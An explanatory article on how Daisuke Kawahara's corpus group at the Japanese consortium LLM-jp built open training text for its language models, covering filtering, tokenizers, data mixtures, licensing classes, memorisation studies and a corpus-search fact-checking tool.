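# Daisuke Kawahara and the building of open Japanese language models at LLM-jp

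## What is LLM-jp, why was it started, and what is Kawahara's part in it?

LLM-jp is a Japanese research community that builds large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, and publishes them with the text used to train them. The National Institute of Informatics (NII), a public research institute in Tokyo, has hosted it since May 2023. Sadao Kurohashi, NII's director-general, founded and leads the community. Daisuke Kawahara, a professor at Waseda University in Tokyo, leads the team that prepares the training text.

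A language model estimates which word comes next. Kurohashi (2024) explains this with a toy corpus (a corpus is the text a model learns from). Five snippets begin "I, an apple", and the next word is the verb because Japanese puts the verb last. Three continue with "ate", one with "bit" and one with "hit", so "ate" gets a probability of 0.6 and the other two get 0.2 each. A large model makes the same kind of estimate using a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. In pre-training, the first and largest stage, the network starts with random parameter values, repeatedly predicts the next token across the whole corpus, and adjusts its parameters after each error. Fine-tuning then uses example questions and answers to train the model to follow instructions rather than merely continue a text. Kurohashi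 puts ChatGPT's pre-training corpus at 300 billion words and its instruction data at 77,000 examples. With proportions like these, a model has to learn most of a language from the pre-training corpus.

Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, while a fully open model also comes with its training data and code. Kurohashi (2025), in *LLM-jp/NII-LLMC*, names Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek as companies that have moved towards openness but keep their training data closed, and counts Pythia, OLMo, LLM360 and Apertus as fully open projects like his own. LLM-jp's catalogue, *Overview of Japanese LLMs*, lists models trained from scratch separately from those made by continual pre-training, in which a team takes an existing model, often a foreign one such as Meta's Llama, and trains it further on Japanese text. LLM-jp trains its models from scratch, which takes much more computing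 than continual pre-training but avoids building on a model whose original training data the team cannot inspect.

### From a conference panel to a national centre

On 14 March 2023 the board of Japan's Association for Natural Language Processing held an emergency panel at the society's annual meeting on whether ChatGPT would end natural language processing, the field that tries to make computers handle human language. Kentaro Inui of Tohoku University chaired it. Kurohashi, then at Kyoto University and about to take over NII, was one of five panellists, and his answer, in the Association for Natural Language Processing's *ChatGPTで自然言語処理は終わるのか* (2023), was "YES". He meant the older tasks of splitting sentences into words, parsing them, restoring omitted phrases, summarising and translating. He thought a new field would begin, closer to people and society, but that it would need fully open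 models, and he called on everyone to build one together. Jun Suzuki of Tohoku University, another panellist, had reviewed what OpenAI had published about ChatGPT and found no detailed paper. The first mystery on his list was why the system worked so well in languages other than English.

The study group that followed first met on 15 May 2023, with 29 people. *LLMをめぐる諸課題* ("Issues surrounding LLMs"; Kurohashi, 2023) reproduces the early programmes, which list Kawahara at each of the first three meetings. At the first, he surveyed existing language models with Saku Sugawara of NII and Shuhei Kurita of the research institute RIKEN. At the second, in June, he and Yohei Kuga of the University of Tokyo led the discussion of working groups and of how to use mdx, a computing platform that Japanese universities and institutes run jointly. At the third, in July, 150 people attended and Kawahara reported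 for the corpus group.

LLM-jp had more than 500 members by October 2023, when it released its first model, with 13 billion parameters. Membership passed 1,500 by June 2024, and NII's *Release of New Japanese LLMs*, which announced the LLM-jp-4 models, reported over 2,600 participants on 31 March 2026. These figures count everyone who has joined, many of whom presumably come to listen. In November 2025 Kurohashi put the much smaller paid core at about 20 project researchers and 50 graduate assistants.

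LLM-jp started with volunteers, and public funding came later. In April 2024 NII opened a research centre for large language models, LLMC, with about 30 researchers and developers. The centre was set up to carry out an education ministry project on the transparency and reliability of generative AI, which runs to fiscal 2028. In the lecture *LLM-jp*, Kurohashi (2024) describes LLM-jp as an activity that LLMC hosts and that stays completely open, while LLMC itself may do some closed work when it develops data or collaborates with companies.

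That promise is unusually broad, covering LLM-jp's models, data, tools and technical documents, as well as its discussions and failures. Anyone who agrees with this purpose may join. *LLM-jp* (2024), the consortium's technical paper, reports that nobody in the model-building group had solid experience of training a model with more than 10 billion parameters on more than ten computing nodes. It also describes a network switch fault that lost data travelling between the processors. The engineers could not fix it in time, so they cut the cluster from 128 graphics processors to 96. Training then halted several times and had to be restarted manually, so a run that could have taken 21 days took 26. These details would be useful to a university planning its first large run.

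In the paper, the promise covers both commercial and non-commercial use. Most of the models are released under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits both. However, LLM-jp lists separate terms of use for the final version of its largest 2024 model, the 172-billion-parameter one.

### Four arguments for open Japanese models

Kurohashi outlined the case for such models on the panel and developed it over the following months, and the consortium adopted it in its 2024 paper. The case contains four arguments that need different evidence, though it is usually presented as one.

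The first argument is about who gets to do research. In November 2023 Kurohashi called it unhealthy that a few organisations dominated the work, and remarked that OpenAI was no longer open. The *LLM-jp* paper attributes this dominance to the cost of computing. LLM-jp's *Our Goals* adds that universities and institutes elsewhere, such as the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, were investing in large clusters of processors while Japan lagged far behind. Supporting the argument would require showing that a publicly funded group can train models large enough for its findings to apply to the leading ones. The physicist Passaglia, who studies Japanese language models at the University of Tokyo, told Scientific American in 2023 that the gap to GPT-4 was "just a question of resources". By November 2025 Kurohashi was making the argument in the past tense, to describe the time when GPT-4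 came out.

A second scientific argument, that researchers cannot explain a model whose training data they cannot see, has held up better. Suzuki's mystery is an example. If a model handles Japanese well, an outsider without the corpus cannot tell whether it was trained on plenty of Japanese, was trained on translations, or transferred its skill from English. Even basic facts can be missing. Kawahara compiled a table of eleven large models, which Kurohashi (2022) showed in a talk. It gives the amount of training text as "?" for GPT-2 and "300B?" for both versions of HyperCLOVA, a model from the Japanese company LINE. The argument would be supported by discoveries that required the corpus and not just the parameters, such as tracing a false answer back to the text behind it. But Pythia and OLMo already give researchers the opportunity to make such discoveries, so the argument justifies another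 fully open model, and a Japanese one in particular, only for questions about Japanese or about how ability transfers between languages.

The third argument includes the best-known figure in the case, that Japanese made up 0.11% of the data for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, by the company's own word counts. The *LLM-jp* paper concludes that such models understand and write Japanese less well than English, a claim that experiments can test. It also warns that English-trained models could overshadow Japanese culture if they became the world standard.

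A small percentage of Japanese in the training data doesn't by itself show that a model will learn Japanese poorly. In Kurohashi's 300 billion words, 0.11% is roughly 330 million words of Japanese. In 2025 Kurohashi replaced that figure with 1.4% of FineWeb and FineWeb2, web collections that together hold about 20 trillion tokens, which makes some 280 billion tokens of Japanese. The comparison is loose because words and tokens are different units and the collections have different makers, but the amount of Japanese has clearly grown several hundredfold while the share still looks tiny. A model might learn Japanese very well from 1.4% of a large enough whole. A better test would be to train models of the same size on the same total amount of data, vary only the share of Japanese, and test them all in Japanese.

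Evaluating models on culture requires further tests, with questions whose answers depend on Japan. Translating American tests is not always enough. When Hitomi Yanaka's team adapted an American test of social bias for Japanese, they dropped four of its nine categories, including race and religion, because the two societies differed too much.

The fourth argument, economic security, is the most purely national. The *LLM-jp* paper points to a possible outflow of Japan's intellectual assets if the country relies entirely on foreign models. Kurohashi argued that the worry would remain even if foreign providers placed their servers in Japan and obtained ISMAP, a Japanese security certification. LLM-jp wants control over how well a model covers information in Japanese, the rules for its use, and the confidentiality of what people type into it. In making this case, neither Kurohashi nor the consortium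 measures the risk. Measuring it would require finding out which data go abroad and on what terms, and what a withdrawal of service would cost. A Japanese company can already keep its inputs in the country by running a foreign open-weight model on its own machines, but it still depends on someone else for the next version and doesn't know what text the model was trained on.

The scientific arguments support openness in any language. The security argument supports a Japanese model, but a closed one from a Japanese company might serve just as well, and much the same is true of the argument from language and culture. The case for an open Japanese model therefore needs at least one argument of each kind. Kurohashi accepts all four, so his position is consistent, but a reader who cares only about security, or only about science, could reasonably want a different kind of model.

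Kurohashi and the consortium made these arguments. Kawahara co-wrote the consortium's paper, but his own talk of September 2024, *日本語に強い大規模言語モデルの開発のためのコーパス構築* ("Building a corpus for language models strong in Japanese"), sets out practical problems (Kawahara 2024). He begins with the tension between quantity and quality. Meta used 15 trillion tokens for Llama, while Microsoft sought textbook-quality text for its Phi models. He then asks where to find Japanese text on a large scale, how strictly to filter it, how much English to mix in, and whether a model's output might be too similar to copyrighted works.

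### What Kawahara does, and what he brought

LLM-jp began with three working groups. NII's October 2023 announcement of the first model, *Development of the Large Language Model "LLM-jp-13B" with 13 Billion Parameters*, names Kawahara as leader of the corpus group, Suzuki of model building, and Yusuke Miyao of the University of Tokyo of tuning and evaluation. Kawahara's group prepares the corpus and the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Suzuki's group then pre-trains the model, and Miyao's group fine-tunes and tests it. Kawahara therefore leads one part of the work, not model building or LLM-jp as a whole.

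Early on, Kawahara shared leadership of the corpus group with Keisuke Sakaguchi of Tohoku University. The credits in the *LLM-jp* paper name both as leaders of the group's research, development and discussions, and Tohoku NLP Group's *Release of the Large Language Model "LLM-jp-13B" with 13 Billion Parameters* (2023) also singles out Sakaguchi's work on the training corpus. Later announcements name only Kawahara as leader. By March 2026 there were nine working groups, including newer ones for safety, spoken dialogue and robots, and he still led the corpus group. He is scheduled to speak for it again at the centre's symposium on 5 November 2026, according to the programme in NII's *LLMC シンポジウム* (2026).

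The same credits also distinguish leadership from hands-on work. Hirokazu Kiyomaru and Nobuhiro Ueda developed the first version of the corpus. Tatsuya Hiraoka, Hiroshi Matsuda and Sakaguchi developed the tokenizers. Kawahara is credited as a developer once, as one of five people who made the Japanese web text for the second version. He is also first author of *LLM-jp* (2024), the project's fourteen-page article in the society column of the *Journal of Natural Language Processing*, written with Kuga, Kurohashi, Suzuki and Miyao.

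He came to LLM-jp with experience of both models and language data. In 2022 his laboratory at Waseda released WasedaGPT, a text generator in the style of OpenAI's GPT-2, whose larger version has 1.5 billion parameters. His account on the model-sharing site Hugging Face shows that he also maintains Waseda's Japanese version of RoBERTa. RoBERTa is an older type of model that learns by filling in hidden words, and people use it more to analyse or classify text than to write it.

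The language data go back to at least 2014, when Kawahara, Masatsugu Hangyo and Kurohashi published a corpus of the opening passages of varied documents, annotated with semantic relations. In 2022, Kawahara published JGLUE, a set of tests of Japanese understanding, with Kentaro Kurihara and Tomohide Shibata. Another project was KWJA, an analyser named after Kyoto and Waseda. JHPCN (2023), a Japanese supercomputing network, describes it as a single tool, built on Japanese language models, for finding words, sentence structure and links between sentences. Much of this work belonged to the older field that Kurohashi had said on the panel was over.

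None of this work had required as much text as a large model needs. WasedaGPT was trained on Japanese Wikipedia and the Japanese part of CC-100, a ready-made web collection that another developer, Stockmark, counted at about 10.5 billion tokens. For its first 13-billion-parameter model, LLM-jp wanted more than ten times as much Japanese text, plus a roughly equal amount of English.

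## How did Kawahara's group build the training text?

Kawahara's group based the size of the first corpus on the size of the model, which had 13 billion parameters. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, a rule of thumb from DeepMind researchers for dividing a computing budget between model and data, a model needs roughly 20 tokens of text for each parameter, or about 260 billion tokens in this case. The group prepared 270 billion, of which 130 billion were Japanese, 130 billion were English and 10 billion were program code.

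In 2023 the group mainly wanted to go through the whole process as soon as possible, so it built corpus v1 from existing collections. The Japanese came from Wikipedia and mC4, a multilingual web collection. The English came mostly from the Pile, and the code from the Stack, two collections that other developers already used widely. Suzuki's model-building group wanted to use the best text in the last stretch of training, so Kawahara's group reran its filters with stricter thresholds and selected another 27 billion tokens.

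The table gives the full size of each version, taken from slides Kawahara showed in September 2024 and November 2025. The models did not train on all of this text. The tokenizer also changed, so the counts are only roughly comparable.

| Corpus | Japanese | English | Code | Chinese and Korean | Total | Japanese share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1 (August 2023) | 137B | 181B | 148B | none | 466B | 29% |
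| v2 (December 2023) | 286B | 181B | 148B | none | 615B | 47% |
| v3 (July 2024) | 589B | 950B | 114B | 1B | 1.7T | 36% |
| v4 (June 2025) | 0.7T | 17.7T | 0.2T | 0.85T | 19.5T | 3.6% |

Before v2, the group relied on someone else's selection of Japanese pages. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus* (2024), which describes a rival corpus, Swallow, explains that Japanese training text had mostly come from multilingual collections made overseas, often of unsatisfactory quality. For v2, the group itself extracted Japanese text from the 2013 to mid-2023 portion of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. This doubled the amount of Japanese text, while the amounts of English and code stayed the same.

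The National Diet Library, Japan's national library, archives websites in a project named WARP. For Version 3, it gave LLM-jp a list of their addresses, a source few foreign developers would have had. LLM-jp then collected the pages and PDF files itself, which yielded 207 billion tokens. Summaries in KAKEN, a database of Japanese research grants, added another billion.

Version 4 added patents, laws, parliamentary minutes, news and several more web collections, but the Japanese total rose only from about 590 billion tokens to 700 billion. One reason is that the group removed near-duplicates across the whole Japanese corpus as well as within each part, and cleaned the PDF text further. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) lists only 53 billion tokens from the library's addresses, about a quarter of the v3 figure. Some of the missing text is probably listed under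 another source, since a page that appears in two sources now counts once.

### From web page to token

The filters for v1 were simple. One removed pages from internet domains rarely used in Japan. Another removed documents without any hiragana or katakana, the two Japanese syllabaries. Japanese shares kanji with Chinese, so a page written entirely in kanji may well be Chinese. A third filter removed documents with toxic or offensive words. The companies Retrieva and LINE supplied the domain and harmful-word filters.

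For v2, the group used Uzushio, a tool from the company Works Applications that can process billions of tokens. It removes navigation menus, marks headings and joins the items of a list into a paragraph. It then discards documents that have an unsuitable length, too many links or an unusual proportion of hiragana. It also checks how well each document compresses as a zip file, since a page that shrinks to almost nothing is repetitive and one that barely shrinks is probably not ordinary prose.

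The next filter uses perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. If the model gives the n words of a paragraph the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the perplexity is (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n). If each word has a probability of 1/50, for example, the perplexity is 50. Uzushio calculates perplexity with KenLM, a small, fast kind of model based on counts of word sequences. Fluent prose gets a low value, while a string of product codes gets a high one. The filter can also remove good but unusual writing, such as poetry or dialect.

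Near-duplicates need a different method, because comparing every document with every other would take far too long. SimHash reduces each document to a short fingerprint. It cuts the text into small pieces, converts each piece into a string of ones and zeros, and keeps the more common digit at each position. If three pieces give 1011, 1001 and 0011, the fingerprint is 1011. If someone edits the third piece so that it gives 0110, the fingerprint is still 1011. Two copies of a news story with different advertisements will therefore have nearly the same fingerprint, and the program can delete one of them. The group can make the deletion stricter or looser by changing how closely the fingerprints must match.

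For the last step, LLM-jp uses a unigram tokenizer, which gives every token a probability and splits each sentence into the sequence of tokens with the highest product of probabilities. The early versions began with separate vocabularies of 30,000 tokens for Japanese, 20,000 for English and 10,000 for code. The developers merged these, removed about 10,000 duplicates, and estimated the probabilities again on the combined text. Starting with separate vocabularies let the developers control how much of the final vocabulary each language received.

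Japanese is written without spaces, so a tokenizer trained on raw web pages can learn an entire stock phrase from a website menu as a single token. To prevent this, the developers first split the Japanese text into words with MeCab, an older analysis program, and built the tokenizer's vocabulary from the result. The finished tokenizer works without MeCab.

For LLM-jp-4, Liu and colleagues dropped the merging and trained one tokenizer on a mixture of English and code (68%), Japanese (18%), Chinese (9%) and Korean (5%), with a vocabulary of 196,608 tokens. They chose the proportions by testing how compactly tokenizers trained on different mixtures encoded each language. They also tried tokens that run across spaces, which compressed text better but made the models worse at their tasks. Splitting numbers into single digits made the models better at mathematics.

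### Did the new Japanese text make better models?

Before training the second 13-billion-parameter model, Suzuki's group compared three Japanese corpora: v1, a test version of v2, and Swallow, whose makers had extracted 312 billion characters from 21 Common Crawl snapshots. The English text and code came from the same sources in all three comparisons. The group lightly fine-tuned the models, then scored them on llm-jp-eval, which has mostly short tasks with reference answers, and on Japanese Vicuna QA, which has open-ended questions. The main results from *LLM-jp* were as follows.

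| Japanese text | Model size | Vocabulary | llm-jp-eval | Japanese Vicuna QA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1, 131B tokens | 7B | 100,000 | 0.548 | 34.26 |
| Swallow, 147B tokens | 7B | 50,000 | 0.561 | 35.38 |
| v2 test version, 135B tokens | 7B | 50,000 | 0.562 | 43.52 |
| v2 test version, 135B tokens | 13B | 50,000 | 0.577 | 47.00 |
| v2 test version, 131B tokens | 13B | 100,000 | 0.576 | 50.74 |

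LLM-jp concluded that v2 seemed better than both v1 and Swallow. On llm-jp-eval, v2 and Swallow are practically tied, so the case for v2 rests on its eight-point lead in the open-ended test, which it achieved with slightly less Japanese text than Swallow. The two 13-billion-parameter models differ by almost four points, mainly because of their vocabularies, and LLM-jp considered the effect of vocabulary too small to support a conclusion. If a four-point difference can be noise, an eight-point lead is encouraging but not overwhelming, especially with only one score for each setting.

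The v1 model in the table also had a larger vocabulary than the other two small models, which makes that comparison harder to interpret. Because the trial compared whole corpora, it cannot show whether the perplexity filter, the removal of duplicates or the choice of pages helped most. LLM-jp adopted the last model in the table as its v2.0 model.

### How much Japanese did LLM-jp-4 read?

Version 1 gave Japanese and English equal shares of the training text, and LLM-jp kept that ratio for v2 while noting that it needed further study. By v4 the ratio was no longer feasible. LLM-jp-4 was pre-trained on 10.5 trillion tokens, but about 645 billion Japanese tokens were available, by Liu and colleagues' detailed count. Making Japanese half of the total, or 5.25 trillion tokens, would have meant training on all of the Japanese text about eight times.

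The 3.6% in the first table understates the share of Japanese in the models' training text, partly because LLM-jp never used a large part of the English. The group scored English web pages for educational value and gave the lowest class, 8.9 trillion tokens, a weight of zero. Excluding those tokens raises the Japanese share to about 6.4%.

The other reason is repetition. Each part of the corpus has a sampling weight, and its share of the training text is proportional to its size times its weight. Patents, Wikipedia, parliamentary minutes and other selected sources have a weight of 8. The two largest Japanese web collections and the most educational English pages have a weight of 4, while the middle class of English pages has a weight of 1. With these weights, Japanese makes up 3.4 trillion of 21.9 trillion weighted tokens, or 15.7%. A second phase with more code lowered this to 14.1%. Over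 all of pre-training, Japanese made up about 15% of the training text, or roughly 1.6 trillion tokens. That is about twelve times as much Japanese as the first model was trained on, even though the share fell from nearly half.

The weights in Kawahara's slides refer to a run of 20 trillion tokens, but the actual run was about half as long, so a weight of 8 does not mean that the model trained on the text eight times. It trained on the best text about 3.7 times and on the large Japanese web collections about 1.8 times.

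Liu and colleagues chose these weights by trial and error. They trained a 7.7-billion-parameter model on 400 billion tokens from each of 13 mixtures and compared the models on Japanese tasks. The starting mixture, with all weights equal, was 91.1% English and 3.5% Japanese. They used each result to decide what to try next, because a systematic search would have taken too much compute.

Small trials of this kind can show that a larger proportion of patents and encyclopaedia articles helps, but not what happens when a model trains on the same patents almost four times. If the trials drew on the full corpus, a run of 400 billion tokens would cover only about 15% of the text with a weight of 8 and would repeat almost nothing. Kawahara also mentions trials with 2 trillion tokens, but even those would not complete one pass through that text. Repetition has a known drawback too, since models are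 more likely to memorise text that they train on often.

### Changing the corpus halfway

The group also divided pre-training into stages. Kawahara cites SmolLM3, an open model from Hugging Face, for this plan. A long run gives developers time to find better data, so LLM-jp-4 started on v4 and switched to an improved version, v4.1, after 6.3 trillion tokens. By then the model had trained on the main Japanese web text about once. The remaining 4.2 trillion tokens contained more mathematics and nearly twice the share of code. LLM-jp had done something similar on a small scale in 2023, when it saved its best 27 billion tokens for the end of training.

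To decide what to change in the training text, Liu and colleagues tested five options: newer code, less English web text, more mathematics, a Japanese-English parallel corpus and Japanese PDF documents. They used eight training runs rather than the 32 needed to test every combination, and included each change in four of them. Each run continued training a partly trained model for about 210 billion tokens. Only adding mathematics had a statistically significant effect, and only on one of two test suites, where it raised the average score by an estimated 0.008.

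The other four changes may still have helped. Eight runs with five changes leave very little information for estimating chance variation, so a change needs a very consistent effect to pass. The design also can't separate the effect of each change from the combined effects of certain pairs, which Liu and colleagues assumed were small. They adopted the newer code anyway, because it seemed to help on programming and knowledge questions, and left out the two sources of extra Japanese.

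A shorter stage called mid-training followed. It used 1.26 trillion tokens, half from the v4.1 mixture and half from questions and answers, many of them written by other language models. Based on the published data weights, Japanese again made up about 16% of the tokens. The report lists Kawahara among the six people who selected the pre-training data and the six who selected the mid-training data.

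### What the group may use and publish

The group assigns every source to one of five classes, based on what LLM-jp is permitted to do with the text. LLM-jp may train on L1 text, show it to users as search results, and redistribute it. It may train on L2 text and show it in search results, but not redistribute it. It may use L3 text only for training, and may not use LZ text at all. In 2024 Kawahara defined the remaining class, LX, as text that LLM-jp would not use for pre-training, but the 2026 rules allow it in internal experiments, though not in any model meant for release.

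Models built from L2 and L3 text are therefore not fully open in the strictest sense, because outsiders cannot download all of the training text. LLM-jp-4's pre-training used one L2 source, a web corpus that the National Institute for Japanese Language and Linguistics supplied under a joint research agreement with NII, and one L3 source, a news collection. Together they contain only 38 billion tokens, about 6% of the Japanese text, or 9% after weighting. LLM-jp's own standard is that others must be able to obtain a source or build an equivalent from public information. This is weaker than releasing the text itself, since an equivalent would not let an outsider repeat the training exactly. LLM-jp's release page offers v4.1 and both mid-training corpora for download.

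Developers now use language models to select and rewrite training text, but the terms of some models restrict how people can use the output. LLM-jp therefore excludes data made with OpenAI's closed GPT models, Anthropic's Claude or Meta's Llama, even if the dataset itself has a permissive licence.

This rule excluded MegaMath-Web-Pro-Max, a mathematics collection the group wanted. Its makers had used Llama to choose and rewrite pages, and Kawahara warned that using the collection would oblige LLM-jp to pass on Llama's licence. That licence sets rules for naming new models and adds conditions for services with very many users. The group rebuilt the collection from Common Crawl with gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model under the Apache 2.0 licence. The new version, which passed the test above, has more documents (83 million instead of 69 million) but fewer tokens (67.4 billion instead of 79.4 billion).

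The English web text needed the same treatment. FineWeb-Edu, a popular selection of educational pages, relied on Llama's ratings of 450,000 documents. LLM-jp had Alibaba's Qwen3-32B rate the same documents with the same instructions, then trained a small classifier on those ratings and applied it to all 24.5 billion pages. This took about a day and a half on 128 processors.

Rebuilding solves the licence problem but not the problem of closed training data. Alibaba and OpenAI have not published the data used to train Qwen3 and gpt-oss, and these models determine which English pages are in LLM-jp-4's training text and how some of its mathematics is worded. Researchers can inspect that text but cannot trace why particular pages were selected or why the mathematics was worded as it was.

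### The shortage of Japanese text

In both 2024 and 2025, Kawahara said the group's goal was 3 trillion Japanese tokens. Version 4 had about 0.7 trillion, less than a quarter of that. Version 4.1 changed only the mathematics and code, so the Japanese total stayed the same.

Crawling more pages adds less text than one might expect. In 2024 Kawahara listed the linguistics institute's web corpus, with about 600 million pages, as a promising source. It contributes 25.7 billion tokens to v4, or about 43 per page, presumably because many of the pages duplicated text the group already had. Two thirds of the Japanese text in v4 still comes from two collections based on Common Crawl. Ishihara (2026), in *独自日本語Webコーパス構築のための巡回クロール基盤構築* ("Building a crawler for an original Japanese web corpus"), says only about 5% of Common Crawl is Japanese. He also says the archive limits how many pages it takes from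 each site, so it may miss much of the most useful material. His company, SB Intuitions, built its own crawler for that reason.

Books and papers would improve the quality of the corpus. In November 2025 Kawahara's list included about 300,000 scanned publications from the National Diet Library, roughly 5 million papers from the journal platform J-STAGE, and 3 million pairs of images and text from classical Japanese works. None of these appears in the pre-training corpus for LLM-jp-4. Even at a generous 10,000 tokens per paper and 150,000 per publication, the papers and publications would add only about 95 billion tokens, while the group is short by some 2.3 trillion. The library's publications and the classical works would also make the corpus less open, because Kawahara puts them in L3 and L2 respectively.

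Much more Japanese text exists outside the open collections. The National Institute of Information and Communications Technology, another public research body, reports that it has built 44.3 terabytes of Japanese training text from 70 billion web pages. At three bytes per character and about two characters per token, that would be over 7 trillion tokens. The comparison is rough because the institute may count duplicates differently, but it suggests that Japanese training text is scarce partly because a project like LLM-jp can't collect and share all the text that exists.

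In 2025 Kawahara added synthetic data, which is text written by a language model, to the sources for the 3 trillion. LLM-jp's *Resources*, a list of the community's talks, includes one by Hirokazu Kiyomaru on using such data when real text runs short. Synthetic text can restate a fact in many ways, which reduces the need to train the model on the same page repeatedly. It is less likely than the missing books and papers to supply facts about Japan that the model generating the text never learned.

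## What does an open corpus let researchers check?

Drawing on his group's work, Kawahara argued in September 2024 that openness helps researchers investigate a model's doubtful sentences, because they can search its training corpus for the text behind them. Outsiders can't do this for GPT-4, or even for an open-weight model such as Llama 3.

Kawahara saw three uses for such a search. It could show users the documents that seem to lie behind an answer, so they can judge how far to trust it. It could credit an author when a model's output closely resembles a copyrighted work. It could also help explain hallucinations, the plausible but false statements that language models produce. These uses require access to the corpus, but the corpus doesn't have to be public. OpenAI or Meta could run the same search internally, though everyone else would have to trust the results without checking them.

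### What the first model memorised

Researchers can test the copyright worry by measuring how much of a model's training text it can reproduce. Hirokazu Kiyomaru, Issa Sugiura, Kawahara and Kurohashi did this for LLM-jp's first 13-billion-parameter model in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024). They gave the model the start of a passage from its corpus and compared its continuation with the original. In Kawahara's example, the passage is Article 9 of Japan's constitution, which renounces war.

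The team counted a passage as memorised if the continuation scored at least 0.75 on BLEU, a measure of overlap from machine translation. BLEU takes the share of single tokens in the output that also occur in the real text (p₁), and the same share for sequences of two, three and four tokens (p₂, p₃ and p₄). The standard score is (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4), with a penalty if the output is too short. In a 50-token continuation, four wrong tokens spread well apart give about 0.79, which passes, while five give about 0.73, which fails. The test therefore detects copying with small changes, but not a thorough paraphrase.

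The team found that whether the model reproduced a passage depended on how often the passage occurred in the corpus, how long the prompt was, and how late in training the passage last appeared. The model almost never reproduced passages that occurred about 10 times or fewer. For passages with 10 to 100 occurrences, longer prompts and later appearances both made reproduction more likely, and in the most favourable combination the model reproduced about 60%. It stopped reproducing even frequent passages if they had not appeared for a while.

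The 60% is a peak for frequent text, so it doesn't measure how much of the whole corpus the model memorised. The effect of timing matters for LLM-jp's methods because the project saved its best text for the end of training, when memorisation is most likely.

These rates may not hold for later models. LLM-jp-4 trained on its best text nearly four times, a repetition rate at which the first model memorised almost nothing. But any duplicates left in the data would raise the real number of repetitions, and LLM-jp-4 trained on about 35 times more text in total than the first model. In November 2025 Kawahara still listed memorisation and forgetting among his group's research tasks, but gave no newer figures.

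*A Multi-Perspective Analysis of Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) found that training order did not affect what Pythia's 12-billion-parameter model memorised, so timing may not matter in all open models. It also found that models can generate paraphrases of memorised sentences, which a BLEU test would tend to miss. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) covers 20 models from six families, including Pythia and three generations of OLMo. According to this paper, few models are usable for such research because it requires their training data. This supports Kawahara's argument, although none of the 20 models came from LLM-jp.

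### Searching the training text

The *LLM-jp* paper describes two kinds of search that the corpus group explored. Word-based search finds documents that share words with the model's output. It works best when the output contains distinctive words, and it can find verbatim copying. Meaning-based search uses another model to convert each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. With a multilingual model, it can match a Japanese answer to an English document. This could help answer Suzuki's question about why ChatGPT worked so well outside English. If a model's Japanese answer contains a fact that appears in the corpus only in English, the model probably learned that fact from English text.

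Kawahara showed two search results about the folk belief that catfish cause or predict earthquakes. One was a Wikipedia article from step 28,955 of the model's 61,000 training steps. The other was a page from the Geological Survey of Japan, from step 168. Each result included the text, dataset, web address and training step.

An ordinary web search can't give the training step at which a text appeared. Knowing the step lets researchers combine the search with the memorisation results. For example, a model is unlikely to reproduce a page from step 168 word for word unless the same text appeared again later.

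### Checking an answer claim by claim

By November 2025 the group had built a checking system around its corpus search for the LLM-jp-3 models. Kawahara demonstrated it with a sentence that calls Donald Trump a US president from the Democratic Party. The system first splits the sentence into two claims, that Trump belongs to the Democratic Party and that he is US president, so that it can show which one is wrong. It then searches the corpus for text about each. A passage about Trump running as a Republican contradicts the first claim, and one that lists him as the 45th and 47th president supports the second.

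*LLM-jp FactCheck* (Kiyomaru, Deguchi and colleagues, 2026), which lists Kawahara last of ten authors, describes the system in more detail. A user chats with the model and presses a button to check an answer. The program skips greetings, questions and opinions, because no source can settle them. For each remaining claim, it runs a word-based search over passages of up to 300 tokens, keeps the three best matches, and labels the claim as supported, contradicted or unclear. The tool is for open models but relies on a closed one, OpenAI's GPT-4o, to split answers into claims and label them. Users can still read the passages and decide whether they agree with the label.

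The team tested the system on ten right and ten wrong quiz answers from the 172-billion-parameter LLM-jp-3 model. The search found supporting text in the corpus for all ten right answers and for none of the wrong ones. For eight of the wrong answers, it found text that gave the correct fact. For instance, the model gave around 10 pm as the end of prime time on Japanese television, although a page in its corpus had the correct time, 11 pm.

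Kiyomaru and colleagues conclude that false answers don't necessarily come from false training text. This suggests that removing errors from the corpus would not have fixed these answers. The model either failed to retain the facts or failed to recall them. The team acknowledges that the search may have missed text that supported the errors. A word-based search is particularly likely to miss false statements that use different words.

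The ten right answers are weaker evidence. Kiyomaru and colleagues suggest that the model learned these facts from direct statements and did not have to combine fragments. However, the corpus contained the correct fact for eight of the ten wrong answers as well as for all ten right ones. That difference could easily be chance, so the presence of a fact hardly predicts whether the model will get it right. Counting how often each fact appears would be more informative, given how much frequency mattered for memorisation.

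The search also uncovered a leaked test question. The model correctly named the Jets as the Sharks' rivals in *West Side Story*, but its corpus included an article about the quiz competition that contained both the question and the answer, so the model may have been right partly because it had trained on them. Outsiders often suspect closed models of the same problem, but they can't search the training data for proof.

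OLMoTrace, a comparable tool from the Allen Institute for AI for its OLMo models, looks for word-for-word matches between an answer and the training text. A long exact match is good evidence of copying, and no second model has to interpret it. But OLMoTrace misses text that expresses the same fact in other words, and users must work out whether a match supports the answer. In the Trump example, it could match "Democratic Party" to many documents without revealing the mistake. LLM-jp's system gives a verdict, which is more convenient but adds another source of error.

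### How good are the verdicts?

To measure that error, the group needed examples that people had split into claims and judged by hand. Kawahara's plan covered answers to about 400 quiz questions and 100 chat messages, with about 5,000 claims in total. The answers came from the 13-billion-parameter LLM-jp-3 model, which the team chose partly because it hallucinates often enough to provide examples.

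*Constructing a Japanese Claim Decomposition Dataset for Fact-Checking of LLM-Generated Texts* (Masano, Keyaki and colleagues, 2026) describes how annotators split model answers into claims. Each claim had to make sense on its own and stay close to the original wording, and the claims together had to preserve the original information. In a check reported in an earlier Japanese paper by Masano and colleagues, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B classified about 98% of the claims as following from the original answers. This shows that the annotators added very little, though they may still have left information out. Automatic splitting was much less accurate. The best prompt scored 0.53 on quiz answers and 0.43 on chat answers, where 1 would mean that every claim matched.

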